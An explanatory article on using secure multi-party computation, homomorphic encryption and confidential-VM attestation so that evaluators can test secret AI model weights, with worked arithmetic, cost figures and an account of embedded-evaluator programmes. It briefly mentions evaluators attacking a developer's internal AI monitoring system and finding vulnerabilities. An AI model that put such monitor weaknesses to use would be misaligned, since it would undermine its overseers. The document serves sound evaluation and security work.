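# Secure computation and attestation for third-party access to AI model code and weights

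## Why outside contractors need access and what each side must protect

A large AI model consists of code and weights. The code is ordinary software that trains and runs the model. The weights are the billions of numbers that training produces, and they hold the model's abilities. Many AI companies keep both secret but often want outsiders to work on them. An engineering firm might port the software, a hospital might contribute data, and an auditor might look for dangerous behaviour. These contractors, a term that here includes evaluators and auditors, have secrets too. Secure computation is a family of techniques for running a program on inputs that their owners keep hidden from one another. Attestation is a report, signed by a chip, about the software loaded on it, which lets a distant party check that the agreed program is running. With these tools, the two sides can work together without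 first handing over what they want to protect.

### Three jobs and their secrets

A developer, the company that owns the code and weights, may ask a contractor to build a finished program from private source code, perhaps a version for a new chip. The source shows how the company trains its models, and an engineer who has read it takes that knowledge to the next client. The contractor may bring a compiler or library that it sells elsewhere and does not want copied. Whoever later installs the program wants evidence that it was built from the agreed source with nothing secretly added, and the usual way to get that evidence is to read the source.

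A contractor may also fine-tune the model, which means training the finished model further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. Fine-tuning can alter every weight, or it can leave the original weights fixed and train a small set of added weights, called an adapter, which changes the model's behaviour when the two are loaded together. The contractor usually supplies the examples, which may be patient records or twenty years of an engineering firm's fault reports.

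When outside evaluators test a model, the developer wants to keep its weights secret, and the evaluators want to do the same with their tests. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) lists capital investment, intellectual property and potential dual-use capabilities (abilities that serve weapons work as well as peaceful work) as reasons to guard the weights. A stolen copy works as well as the original, and the owner cannot recall it. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) gives reasons for evaluators to hide their tests. A company that sees the questions can train its model on them. A private auditing firm's business may depend on its questions, and a government's questions about, say, biological weapons may be secret for national security reasons.

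Leaked tests are a documented problem. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xu and others that found strong evidence of benchmark leakage in roughly half of the 31 models it examined, and a 2026 study by Schaeffer and others that found score inflation grew with the amount of contamination and the size of the model. Leaks can be accidental, because logged prompts can end up in the next training run. An honest developer therefore has its own reason to avoid seeing the questions, since nobody can then attribute a good score to a leak.

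A single case can involve all three jobs. Suppose a developer has a model with 70 billion weights. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, they take up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. The developer also has private training code that somebody must build into a program. A contractor has a private dataset for fine-tuning and a private test set. They agree to train an adapter on the dataset, then run the test set on the model with the adapter loaded. The developer will keep the adapter, with a signature that records where it came from. The contractor will receive one number, the test score.

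### Whom the ordinary arrangements expose

The developer could send the contractor the 140 gigabytes of weights. The contractor would then keep its data and tests private and could run any kind of test, including those that read or steer the model's internal activity. This seldom happens, because only the developer's assets are exposed. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received unencrypted frontier weights to keep a benchmark secret. They write that evaluators who do get access to the weights tend to have deep relationships with the company or work as its employees.

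With access through an application programming interface (API), the contractor sends prompts to the developer's servers and gets answers back. The weights stay with the developer, but the contractor's test questions are exposed, because the developer's machines receive every one in plain text. The contractor also cannot tell which model is answering and sees little of the model. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, grade access from "black-box" (inputs and outputs only) through "grey-box" (some internals, such as activations or sampling probabilities) to "white-box" (everything). They place "de facto white-box" access just below white-box; at this level, the evaluator can run any process on the model but cannot copy its parameters. Secure computation is meant to provide roughly this level of access.

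Developers can offer more than standard API access and set the terms by contract. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI supplied the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. In return, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account (METR, 2026). Contracts can bind the developer too, most often through a promise to log nothing, but the contractor has no way to check that the promise is kept. If the contractor's prompts leak into training, the only sign may be a suspiciously good score a year later, and a lawsuit cannot make the test questions secret again.

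Remote queries are a less familiar compromise. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes a trial in which EleutherAI, a research group, hosted a private training dataset and an outside evaluator searched it for material on three biological agents without seeing the data. The evaluator wrote search code using mock data in the same format, then submitted it. EleutherAI could then review the code, run it on more than 200,000 real documents, inspect the roughly 60 it flagged, and release only a summary. This gives the developer good control, but it also shows the developer the contractor's full method. Working blind also made the search less accurate. The search for "influenza" found only 57 per cent of the documents known to be relevant, and OpenMined concluded that evaluators should measure the accuracy of their methods elsewhere beforehand. The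 evaluator also had to trust that EleutherAI ran the agreed search on the promised data, a gap OpenMined listed as future work.

### Evaluators inside the company

The remaining ordinary arrangement is for the contractor to work on site. In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell thought on-site evaluation preferable but not yet feasible. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to it in an essay, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also pledged "employee-like access". Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes "embedded" evaluators who would work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, observe models as they develop during training, and speak directly to staff.

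Trade secrets became an obstacle within weeks. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing unnamed sources, reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. They feared that embedded staff would take proprietary information to rivals, and the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. One of the sources said that information a lab considers crucial intellectual property can also be what someone needs to judge a model's risk.

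Anthropic's promise has gone further than OpenAI's. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture remain off limits. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three tiers, where publication needs Anthropic's approval. METR published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, but it had reviewed such reports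 before the arrangement began, so these reviews are weak evidence of what the new access adds. Faculty, Accenture's AI business and the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named, raises a different doubt. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out that Anthropic will fund the work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group.

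OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first four assessors on 16 November. The materials on offer include model checkpoints (saved copies of the weights from stages of training), source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs, according to OpenAI's list quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But the engagements are narrow and short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives its six-person team four months under scoped rules of access, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks spent on one class of internal tests. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI may withhold information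 from Apollo for reasons of infeasibility, security or intellectual property. One safety researcher complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that nobody has access to the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

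The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilots but judged that they do not meet Altman's pledge, which seems right on the published terms. Embedding does help evaluators find problems. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and, as METR reported on 22 October, found a number of new vulnerabilities. Embedded evaluators can also interview engineers and gauge the mood of a Slack channel, which cryptographic protocols cannot replace. But embedding does not protect the contractor's private tests. An evaluator who runs them on the developer's hardware either reveals them to the developer or has to trust it not to look. The developer's protection consists of rules for the evaluators, who will eventually work elsewhere.

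### The trusted third party

Now suppose that the developer and the contractor both knew somebody incorruptible. The developer would give this person the weights W and the training code C; the contractor would give the dataset D and the test set T. In a locked room the third party would compute

A = train(C, W, D)

s = score(W with A, T)

and then hand the signed adapter A to the developer and the score s to the contractor, burn everything else and say nothing. Nobody of this kind exists, but cryptographers use the fiction as a standard. Roughly, they call a protocol secure if a cheating participant can learn or bring about nothing through it that the same cheat could not have managed when dealing with the third party.

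The computer scientist Andrew Yao gave the classic example of this idea in 1982. Two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without telling each other how much they have. They could each tell a trusted friend, who would announce only which one is richer. Yao showed that they could get the same answer without the friend, by exchanging messages. His work founded secure multi-party computation (MPC). Modern forms of MPC often split each input into random-looking pieces, called secret shares, and compute on those.

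Protected hardware can also replace the friend. Trask and colleagues retell the story with an enclave, a region of a machine that the machine's operator cannot read or alter. One millionaire starts an enclave containing a short open-source program. Both check a signed report that only this program has loaded. They then send in their balances over encrypted connections, and the program outputs who has more, deletes everything and shuts down. The millionaires have to trust the chip's manufacturer, whereas with Yao's method they have to trust mathematics and some assumptions about which problems are hard to compute.

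### The cryptographic parts

Both substitutes provide encryption in use, which protects data during computation. Encryption at rest protects files on a disk, and encryption in transit protects them on the network. But an ordinary processor can only work on unencrypted data, so the program decrypts the 140 gigabytes into memory before it starts, and whoever controls the machine can copy them from there. Enclaves prevent this by encrypting memory with keys that stay inside the chip, while MPC never assembles the data in one place.

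Every procedure uses a few smaller tools, including hash functions. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, 256 bits long in the most common versions. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one bit gives an entirely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. The developer can therefore identify its model in a contract by a 64-character hash without revealing any weights.

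A digital signature shows who vouches for a file. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. The signer computes a signature from the private key and the file's hash, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches both the file and the key. A signature cannot show that the file is any good, or that the signer told the truth about its origin.

A commitment is the digital version of a sealed envelope. To commit to a message m, a party picks a long random number r and publishes the hash of r and m together. Later it reveals both, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that it matches. The party cannot change the message after publishing the hash, and nobody else can read the message until it is revealed. The random number protects messages that are easy to guess, such as a bank balance, because without it anyone could hash every plausible balance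 and see which one matched. In the running case, the contractor might commit to its test set before training starts, so that it cannot later be accused of picking questions to suit the result.

### Secrecy, correctness and the output

People often call an arrangement of this kind "secure" and leave it there. The word covers three properties that can fail separately.

Secrecy of inputs means that nobody learns the weights, code, data or tests from the computation while it runs. Correctness means that the result comes from running the agreed program on the inputs supplied. Trask and colleagues call these privacy and veracity. An arrangement can have either without the other. For example, an API with an honest no-logging policy may keep the contractor's questions private but answer them with a cheaper model than the one agreed. Correctness doesn't guarantee that the inputs are the right ones.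 If the developer supplies a safer model than the one it sells, the third party will compute a correct score for the wrong model. Comparing the hash of the supplied weights with the hash of the product's weights would reveal the substitution.

The remaining property is how much the output reveals even when everything goes as agreed. The poorer millionaire learns that the other has more, and no protocol can prevent this because it is the answer he asked for. If he can repeat the comparison with the same person using invented balances, each answer halves the range of possible fortunes, and thirty rounds are enough to find any fortune up to about a billion dollars to the exact dollar.

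The adapter poses the same problem on a larger scale, because it is trained on the contractor's dataset and the developer keeps it. If the adapter can reproduce a patient's record from that dataset, the developer can extract the record with ordinary prompts. This can happen even if the adapter was handed over by an incorruptible third party that followed every rule.

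## Computing on weights split into secret shares

The simplest form of MPC, additive secret sharing, splits every secret number into two random-looking pieces that add up to it. The developer holds one piece and the contractor holds the other. They compute on the pieces until each holds a piece of the answer, and only then combine their pieces to reveal it.

### Adding and multiplying shares

The arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. If that number is 101 ("modulo 101"), then 108 counts as 7, because 108 − 101 = 7. Suppose one of the developer's weights is 7. The developer picks a random share between 0 and 100, say 60, keeps it, and sends the contractor 48, since 60 + 48 = 108. The contractor sees only the 48, which every possible weight was equally likely to produce, so the contractor learns nothing about the weight, however much computing power it has. The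 contractor splits its own input, 5, in the same way, sending the developer 90 and keeping 16.

The two parties can add shared numbers without communicating. To add 7 and 5, the developer adds its two shares and gets 60 + 90 = 150, which is 49 modulo 101. The contractor adds its shares and gets 48 + 16 = 64. The two results add up to 113, which is 12 modulo 101. Multiplying by a number that both parties know also needs no communication, because each party multiplies its own share.

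Multiplying two secrets is harder. The product (60 + 48) × (90 + 16) contains terms such as 60 × 16, which require a share from each party. The usual solution is a Beaver triple, which the cryptographer Donald Beaver published in 1991. A triple consists of two random numbers, a and b, and their product c. Somebody prepares it in advance and gives each party one share of each number, so that neither party knows a, b or c.

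| | Value | Developer's share | Contractor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight w | 7 | 60 | 48 |
| Input x | 5 | 90 | 16 |
| a | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| b | 20 | 50 | 71 |
| c = a × b | 18 | 100 | 19 |

Each party subtracts its share of a from its share of the weight, and its share of b from its share of the input. They exchange the results and add them up, so that both now know two differences:

d = w − a = 7 − 11 = −4

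e = x − b = 5 − 20 = −15

The contractor learns that the weight minus a is −4, but since it doesn't know a, the weight could still be anything. The developer is equally unable to work out the input from −15. Because w = a + d and x = b + e, the product they want is

w × x = (a + d)(b + e) = c + d × b + e × a + d × e

Both parties know d and e, and they hold shares of a, b and c, so each can work out a share of the right-hand side alone. One of them, here the developer, also adds d × e:

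Developer: 100 + (−4 × 50) + (−15 × 4) + 60 = −100, which counts as 1

Contractor: 19 + (−4 × 71) + (−15 × 7) = −370, which counts as 34

The output shares, 1 and 34, add up to 35, which is 7 × 5. The parties don't have to reveal this result. They can keep the shares and use them in the next step.

The random numbers must be fresh each time. Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) point out in *FuseFSS* that if the same random number hides two secrets, subtracting one published difference from the other gives the exact difference between the secrets.

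Real systems use a much larger wrap-around number, often 2 to the power of 64. Weights are fractions, so the software first multiplies each one by a fixed power of two and rounds it to a whole number. Every multiplication then produces a result with too many digits, and the parties run another small protocol to shorten it. At 64 bits per number, each party's share of the running case's 70 billion weights is 560 gigabytes, four times the size of the original file.

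### From one product to a neural network

A neural network layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and passes the results through a nonlinear function. The matrix multiplication suits MPC well because triples work for whole matrices. The parties can handle millions of multiplications in one exchange of messages and do the rest as ordinary matrix arithmetic on their own graphics processors (GPUs).

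Nonlinear functions are the slow part, because most of them rely on comparisons. Neither party can tell from its own share whether a hidden number is positive, since that depends on both shares and on whether their sum wrapped around. The parties therefore have to convert the number into shares of its bits, work through the carries as in long addition, and take the top bit, which gives the sign. *SecP-Tuning* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for fine-tuning under MPC built on standard protocols of this kind. By its formula, one comparison of 64-bit numbers takes seven rounds. A round is an exchange in which each party must wait for the other's message before continuing.

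Softmax, which transformers (the usual design for language models) apply in every layer, needs many comparisons. It turns a list of scores into positive fractions that add up to one, which determine how much each piece of text draws on the others. Under MPC, the parties find the largest score by comparing scores in pairs and keeping the larger of each pair until one remains. They approximate each exponential by squaring a number eight times, and replace division with a guess that they improve ten times, using two multiplications in a row each time. For a list of 512 scores, this takes roughly a hundred rounds of communication. The parties can process all the lists in a layer at once, but must finish them before starting the next layer.

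The distance between the machines then matters more than their speed. *Beyond Latency* (2026) compares MPC on a local network, where a message and its reply take 0.02 milliseconds, with MPC on a long-distance one, where they take 70 milliseconds. Both parties send at the same time, so each round takes half that time. A hundred rounds take about a millisecond on the local network and 3.5 seconds on the long-distance one. For a model with 24 layers, the softmax steps alone would add nearly a minute and a half of waiting on the long-distance network.

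Batching inputs raises throughput because a round that carries a million comparisons has the same delay as a round that carries one. *Beyond Latency* therefore measures throughput on batches of 128 inputs. A contractor with a thousand test questions could batch them too. But batching does not speed up any single answer, because a model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and each token depends on the ones before it.

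Another approach, function secret sharing, removes most of the communication rounds from a comparison. A helper first gives each party a key that encodes one half of the comparison, adjusted for a random mask that neither party knows. The parties then reveal the sum of the hidden number and the mask. Each party applies its key to this sum locally and gets a share of the answer without sending further messages. *FuseFSS* generates these keys automatically for many nonlinear functions. It ran BERT and GPT-style language models 1.24 to 1.50 times as fast as Sigma, the leading earlier system of this type, with 9 to 16 per cent less traffic. Every value in every run needs a new key. The system also treats the model's weights as public by default, so these results are mainly about hiding users' queries.

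### What each side has to assume

MPC protocols differ in the kind of cheating they protect against. A semi-honest party follows every step correctly but tries to learn private data from the messages it receives, while a malicious party may send any message at all. *SecP-Tuning* and *FuseFSS* both assume semi-honest parties, as most systems for large models do, because protecting against malicious ones adds much more overhead.

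If the contractor only worries that the developer might keep logs, semi-honest security may be enough, because the logs would contain only random-looking shares. Semi-honest security is not enough for a test that the developer wants to pass. Suppose the 35 in the example is a test score. If the developer sends the contractor 2 instead of its correct output share, 1, the contractor calculates 36 and cannot detect the error.

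Protocols with malicious security often prevent this with hidden tags. The parties hold shares of a secret key k, and alongside every value they hold shares of that value multiplied by k. A cheat who adds 1 to a value must also add k to its tag, but nobody knows k. In the toy arithmetic, the cheat has a 1 in 101 chance of guessing it, and with realistic numbers the chance is negligible. Malicious security should also prevent a party from basing its input on somebody else's hidden input. *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning in the Training Phase* (Ma, 2025) calls this property independence of inputs. Without it, a bidder in a sealed auction could take a rival's encrypted bid, add one to it, and win without learning the amount.

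Maliciously secure systems for language models do exist, such as Mosformer, a three-party system for large transformers published in 2025 and cited in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (2026). But even these systems cannot verify that the developer entered the right weights. The usual check, comparing hashes, is hard to do under MPC because nobody sees the whole file, so the parties would have to compute the hash on shares, bit by bit. For 140 gigabytes, this would be a very large additional computation.

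Many systems use two servers that compute on behalf of everyone else, and they assume that the servers do not collude. If the two operators combined their shares, they could read everything. The assumption is easiest to accept when the developer runs one server and the contractor runs the other, because neither would hand over the shares that protect its own secrets. It is weaker when the developer hires a cloud company to run the second server, since the contractor must then trust a firm that the developer pays. If both servers run in the same cloud, one company could read both shares. MPC is fastest when the servers are close together, but *Beyond Latency* argues that non-collusion is difficult to guarantee when they share a building or a provider, and it treats long-distance networks as the realistic case.

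Somebody also has to make the triples. Research papers often give this job to a trusted dealer, a helper who hands out random numbers before the computation and then leaves. The developer cannot be the dealer, because it would know that b is 20 and could add the published difference of −15 to get the contractor's input, 5. An outside dealer never receives the weights or the data, so it needs less trust than the third party it replaces, but it must not reveal the full triples to either side. The developer and contractor can also make the triples together by cryptographic means, though this takes more work. Published speeds often leave this preparation out. *FuseFSS*, for example, assumes a "conceptual dealer" and reports the preparation separately from the online run.

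### Fine-tuning under MPC

Fine-tuning takes much more computation than running a finished model. After the model makes its predictions, a backward pass calculates how each weight contributed to the error, and an optimiser adjusts the weights. Under MPC, both steps add nonlinear operations on shares.

Luo and colleagues report that, under MPC, SecP-Tuning is about 12 times as fast as ordinary fine-tuning and 16 times as fast as ordinary prompt tuning, with 17 and 20 times less traffic, respectively. Prompt tuning leaves the model unchanged and trains a short string of numbers, here equivalent to 50 tokens, that goes in front of every input. The tests used RoBERTa-large, which has about 355 million weights, on three servers with one A100 GPU each. The fast network ran at 3 gigabits per second and the slow one at 100 megabits per second. The figures for one iteration are for 512-token inputs,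 and those for the whole job are for a sentiment task with 47-token inputs.

| Method, all under MPC | One iteration, fast network | Traffic per iteration | One iteration, slow network | Whole job | Traffic, whole job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 652 s | 971 GB | 5,495 s | 65.9 hours | 67.4 TB |
| Ordinary prompt tuning | 882 s | 1,116 GB | 7,287 s | 86.2 hours | 149.4 TB |
| SecP-Tuning | 55 s | 57 GB | 211 s | 8.8 hours | 14.2 TB |

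The saving comes from two changes. First, SecP-Tuning removes the backward pass. The contractor proposes a prompt, the servers run the model on shares and return the output, and the contractor calculates the error on its own machine and uses it to choose the next prompt. This trial-and-error search reduces an iteration to 174 seconds. Second, the system replaces softmax with an approximation based on cosines, which reduces an iteration to 55 seconds. Computing a cosine takes only one round, using a method similar to Beaver's. The parties hold shares, prepared in advance, of a random number t and of its sine and cosine. They reveal x + t, then compute shares of the cosine of x using the formula for the cosine of a difference.

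Some of these figures are inconsistent. The three parts of a full fine-tuning iteration add up to 792 seconds, but the published total is 652. The larger number matches the paper's statement that the backward pass and optimiser take 73 per cent of the time, and it would make SecP-Tuning about 14 times as fast as full fine-tuning, rather than 12. A 3-gigabit link would also need about 43 minutes to carry the reported 971 gigabytes, but the reported iteration time is only 11 minutes. The paper may mix up gigabits and gigabytes, so its ratios are more reliable than its absolute traffic figures.

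The advantage is also smaller across a whole tuning job, because trial-and-error search needs more iterations than gradient descent. On the sentiment task, SecP-Tuning took 8.8 hours against 65.9 for full fine-tuning, about seven times as fast, with roughly a fifth of the traffic. It was slightly more accurate on that task (89.0 per cent against 87.8) but clearly worse at sorting news articles by topic (82.1 against 88.4). The accuracy tests used only 16 training examples per category.

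The poor result for ordinary prompt tuning is the most informative one for the adapter in the running case. Prompt tuning trains far fewer numbers than full fine-tuning, yet it was slower under MPC because the backward pass still has to go through the entire model and the added prompt makes every input longer. Training a small adapter needs the same backward pass, so most of the work it saves in ordinary computing is not saved under MPC. SecP-Tuning avoids the problem, but it doesn't suit this case because the contractor ends up with the tuned prompt and the developer gets nothing. The contractor also sees up to 8,000 of the model's outputs during tuning.

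*PriFT* (Ma, Makri and Zisaric, 2026) reduces the overhead of private training by applying it only to a small neural network. A transformer first turns each input into features (a list of numbers that summarises it), and the small network works on these. PriFT can protect the training with MPC or with homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on encrypted data. MPC performed much better, and both came close to the accuracy of unprotected training. Decrypting the true and predicted labels during training made the MPC version about three times as fast. Revealing the labels may be acceptable for product photos, but in a hospital's data they could be the diagnoses. Somebody must also run the transformer. If the contractor runs it without protection, it needs a copy of the weights, so the model cannot be kept secret from the contractor.

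### Running larger models

Running a model under MPC requires only the forward pass, and researchers have tried it on models with billions of weights. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) collects published performance figures, including about five minutes per token for LLaMA-7B, a model with seven billion weights. BumbleBee takes about eight minutes per token on ordinary processors. Traffic reached about 285 gigabytes in Iron, an early system, and 60 gigabytes in its successor, BOLT. The same paper puts the slowdown from an enclave below 7 per cent.

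The five-minute figure seems to come from the 2023 paper on PUMA, which has it in its title. Newer systems that use GPUs are faster, but the figure gives a sense of the scale. At five minutes per token, a thousand multiple-choice questions with one-token answers would take about three and a half days, and the same number of questions with 200-token answers would take nearly two years. A model with 70 billion weights needs ten times as much arithmetic per token, so the multiple-choice test would take about five weeks and the written one about 19 years. Batching and better hardware could reduce these times considerably, and long questions would increase them. A short multiple-choice test is therefore conceivable under MPC, but a test in which the model works for hours on a software project is not.

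Secure computation is faster if part of the model is public. *SPRINT* (Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann, 2026) starts with a public base model, trains an adapter on private data and splits only the adapter into shares. About 99 per cent of the weights stay public, and each server can multiply by those on its own. This made the system up to 1.6 times as fast as SHAFT, an earlier design, which is a modest gain given how much less it hides. The nonlinear functions still have to run on shares, and *SPRINT* reports that they can take up to 75 per cent of the time.

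### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets one party compute on data that another party has encrypted. The data's owner keeps the key, sends the encrypted data and decrypts the result. The encryption adds a little random noise to each message, and every operation increases the noise. If the noise grows too large, decryption gives the wrong answer, so long computations need a computationally intensive step to refresh the encrypted data. Ma found that homomorphic encryption spent less time on communication than MPC but sent more data and was much slower overall.

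In *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption*, Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues (2025) used homomorphic encryption to train an adapter for Llama-3.2-1B, an open model with one billion weights. The data owner keeps the adapter and encrypts the numbers that go into each layer. A server, which holds the base model's weights unencrypted, multiplies the encrypted numbers by those weights and returns the encrypted result. The owner decrypts it, adds the adapter's contribution, applies the nonlinear functions on its own machine and encrypts the numbers for the next layer. This limits the encrypted work to matrix products in which one matrix is unencrypted, so the noise stays manageable.

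One encrypted training step on 16 tokens took 3,458 seconds on a laptop GPU, or 216 seconds per token. At that speed, the 2,500 steps used in the unencrypted trial runs would take 100 days, although the server's work can be spread over many machines. Frery and colleagues compared the training error of encrypted and unencrypted runs over only the first five steps, where the two matched almost perfectly.

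This arrangement protects the contractor's data and adapter from the workers who do the computing, but it does not protect the developer's weights. The workers can read the weights, and the contractor could work them out even if the developer ran all the servers itself. The contractor receives the product of each weight matrix with any list of numbers it sends. If it sends a list with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else, it gets back one column of the matrix, up to rounding, so it could recover a matrix with 2,048 columns in 2,048 requests. This is harmless with an open model because the weights are already public, but a developer with secret weights could not use the method in this form.

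### Why compilers do not fit

Neural networks suit MPC better than most programs because they perform the same operations in the same order whatever the input. Most software branches depending on its data. Seeing which branch a program took would reveal something about the secret data, so under MPC the parties must compute both branches and then select the right result with a multiplication. They must also run each loop for the maximum number of iterations that any input could require. To look something up at a secret memory address, they must access every address it could be, or use special protocols to disguise the access.

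A compiler, which turns source code into a finished program, mostly reads text of unknown length, looks up names in tables, follows references from one part of the code to another, and tries optimisations that may or may not apply. A one-minute job on a single processor core that carries out three billion instructions per second involves 180 billion instructions, most of which depend on earlier ones. If each required one round of communication, the job would take three weeks on the fastest local network in *Beyond Latency* and 200 years on the long-distance one. Many instructions would require several rounds, and a large program takes far longer than a minute to compile. A developer with secret source code is better off compiling it privately and proving afterwards that it did so correctly, either with an enclave or with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without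 revealing why.

### Jobs for which MPC is a reasonable choice

MPC makes sense when the computation is small, follows a fixed path and involves secrets that neither side would entrust to a chip manufacturer. A good example is checking whether test questions have leaked into training data. Private set intersection, a specialised form of MPC, finds the entries that two lists have in common without revealing the rest. The contractor could enter its test questions and the developer its training documents, and both would learn only how many questions appear in the training data. This catches exact copies but misses paraphrases, and the developer could leave documents out.

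Small classifiers are also practical. *Federated Inference* (2026) ran two small neural networks with CrypTen, the open-source MPC library behind several of the systems above. Answers took under a second with two parties and several seconds with five, excluding network delay. A contractor could use a similarly small private classifier to score a developer's confidential outputs for signs of dangerous content, without revealing the classifier to the developer or the outputs to the contractor. The contractor could also train such a classifier on the developer's features, as PriFT does.

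In the running case, the developer and contractor could use MPC for the last step of the test, comparing the model's answers with the contractor's secret answer key. The model would produce its answers by some other protected method, and the two parties would hold them as shares. Multiple-choice questions need one comparison each, and all thousand comparisons can run in the same few rounds.

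## Setting up an enclave and checking its attestation

Most work on large models is too slow under MPC, so the developer and the contractor would normally use an enclave. In the running example, they might rent a server from a cloud company (the host) and do the whole job in an enclave on it. The host owns the hardware and controls what starts and stops on it, so before sending any secrets, both parties need evidence that the host cannot read them.

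The enclave is usually a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, and one server can run many of them. The host manages them with a program called a hypervisor, which can normally read all their memory. A confidential virtual machine runs on a processor that blocks this access. AMD's version is called SEV-SNP, and Intel's is called TDX. Intel's older SGX protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine.

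### The chip's secret and the encrypted memory

During manufacture, the chip maker burns a unique secret number into each processor. The processor derives a private signing key from this secret, and the maker publishes a certificate, which is a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a particular genuine chip. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that AMD's chips also use the version numbers of their firmware (the built-in software that runs the chip) to derive the key, so a chip with outdated firmware cannot produce the signature of an updated one.

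On AMD chips, a small separate processor called the AMD Secure Processor protects the keys. It starts before the main cores, and the hypervisor cannot inspect it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of confidential virtual machines in public clouds, describes the extra step that Intel's signature requires. TDX first produces a report that only software on the same machine can check. A small enclave signed by Intel then checks the report and signs it with an attestation key. A key specific to the machine certifies the attestation key, and Intel certifies the machine's key.

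When a confidential virtual machine starts, the processor generates a new random key for its memory. The memory controller encrypts data on its way to the memory modules and decrypts it on its way back. The host can copy the modules' contents, but it gets only encrypted data. Inside the processor, the data is unencrypted.

Encryption does not stop the host from tampering with memory it cannot read. Suppose one page of memory holds a count of the model's wrong answers. The host could save the encrypted page early in the test and put it back near the end, which would erase most of the mistakes from the count. SEV-SNP prevents this with a table that records which virtual machine owns each page of physical memory and the address where the page belongs. The processor checks the table at every access and blocks the hypervisor from writing to the enclave's pages. If the hypervisor substitutes another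 page, the enclave gets an error when it next tries to read that page, and properly written software then shuts down. AMD's earlier versions, SEV and SEV-ES, encrypted memory but did not have this table.

### Measuring the software as it loads

Encrypted memory is no help if the software inside the enclave is malicious. The host starts the machine, so it could load an operating system that quietly copies out the weights. Measured boot creates a record that would expose this. Each layer of software hashes the next layer before starting it and adds the hash to a register, a small store that the hardware protects, using this rule:

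new value = hash(old value followed by the next layer's hash)

Software can extend the register in this way, but cannot reset it or remove anything from it. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026) describes the registers in TDX. The hardware hashes the virtual machine's firmware, which is the first software to run, and stores the hash in a register that stays fixed until the machine shuts down. Four more registers accumulate the hashes of later layers, such as the operating system and its boot settings.

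Suppose the host replaces the kernel, the core of the operating system, with one that steals weights. The genuine firmware hashes the new kernel before starting it, so the register already reflects the change when the new kernel starts. The kernel can add further hashes, but it has no practical way to return the register to the expected value. If the host also replaces the firmware, the hardware's hash of the firmware changes.

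SEV-SNP measures the enclave's initial memory in a single pass. The Secure Processor hashes the memory page by page, along with each page's address, type and permissions, so the same code in a different place or order gives a different measurement. Asad and colleagues note that a typical launch measurement covers the firmware, the kernel, a temporary start-up disk and the boot settings, but nothing that loads afterwards. If the enclave later downloads a program from the internet, the measurement stays the same. Designers can extend the protection to a read-only disk by putting a hash of its contents in the boot settings. The kernel then checks each block against that hash when it reads the disk.

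A final register value does not show which component caused a mismatch. Measured boot is older than confidential virtual machines, and ordinary computers often do it with a separate security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). *TPMSpy* (Lacko and Švenda, 2026) describes how these systems keep an event log of every measured component. The verifier repeats the hash calculation from the log and compares the result with the signed register value. The log needs no protection, because any change to it would give a different result.

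### Tying the report to one conversation

On request, the processor issues a signed report that contains the measurements, firmware versions and settings. AMD's report is about a kilobyte long. Both AMD and Intel leave 64 bytes of the report for the enclave's software to fill in, and the verifier uses these bytes to link the report to a particular session.

When the enclave starts, it generates a temporary pair of keys and keeps the private one in its encrypted memory. The contractor sends the enclave a nonce, a random number it has never used before. The enclave's software hashes the nonce and the public key together, puts the hash in the 64 bytes and requests a report from the processor. It then sends the contractor the report and the public key. The contractor recomputes the hash and, if it matches the one in the report, encrypts its data so that only the holder of the private key can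 read it.

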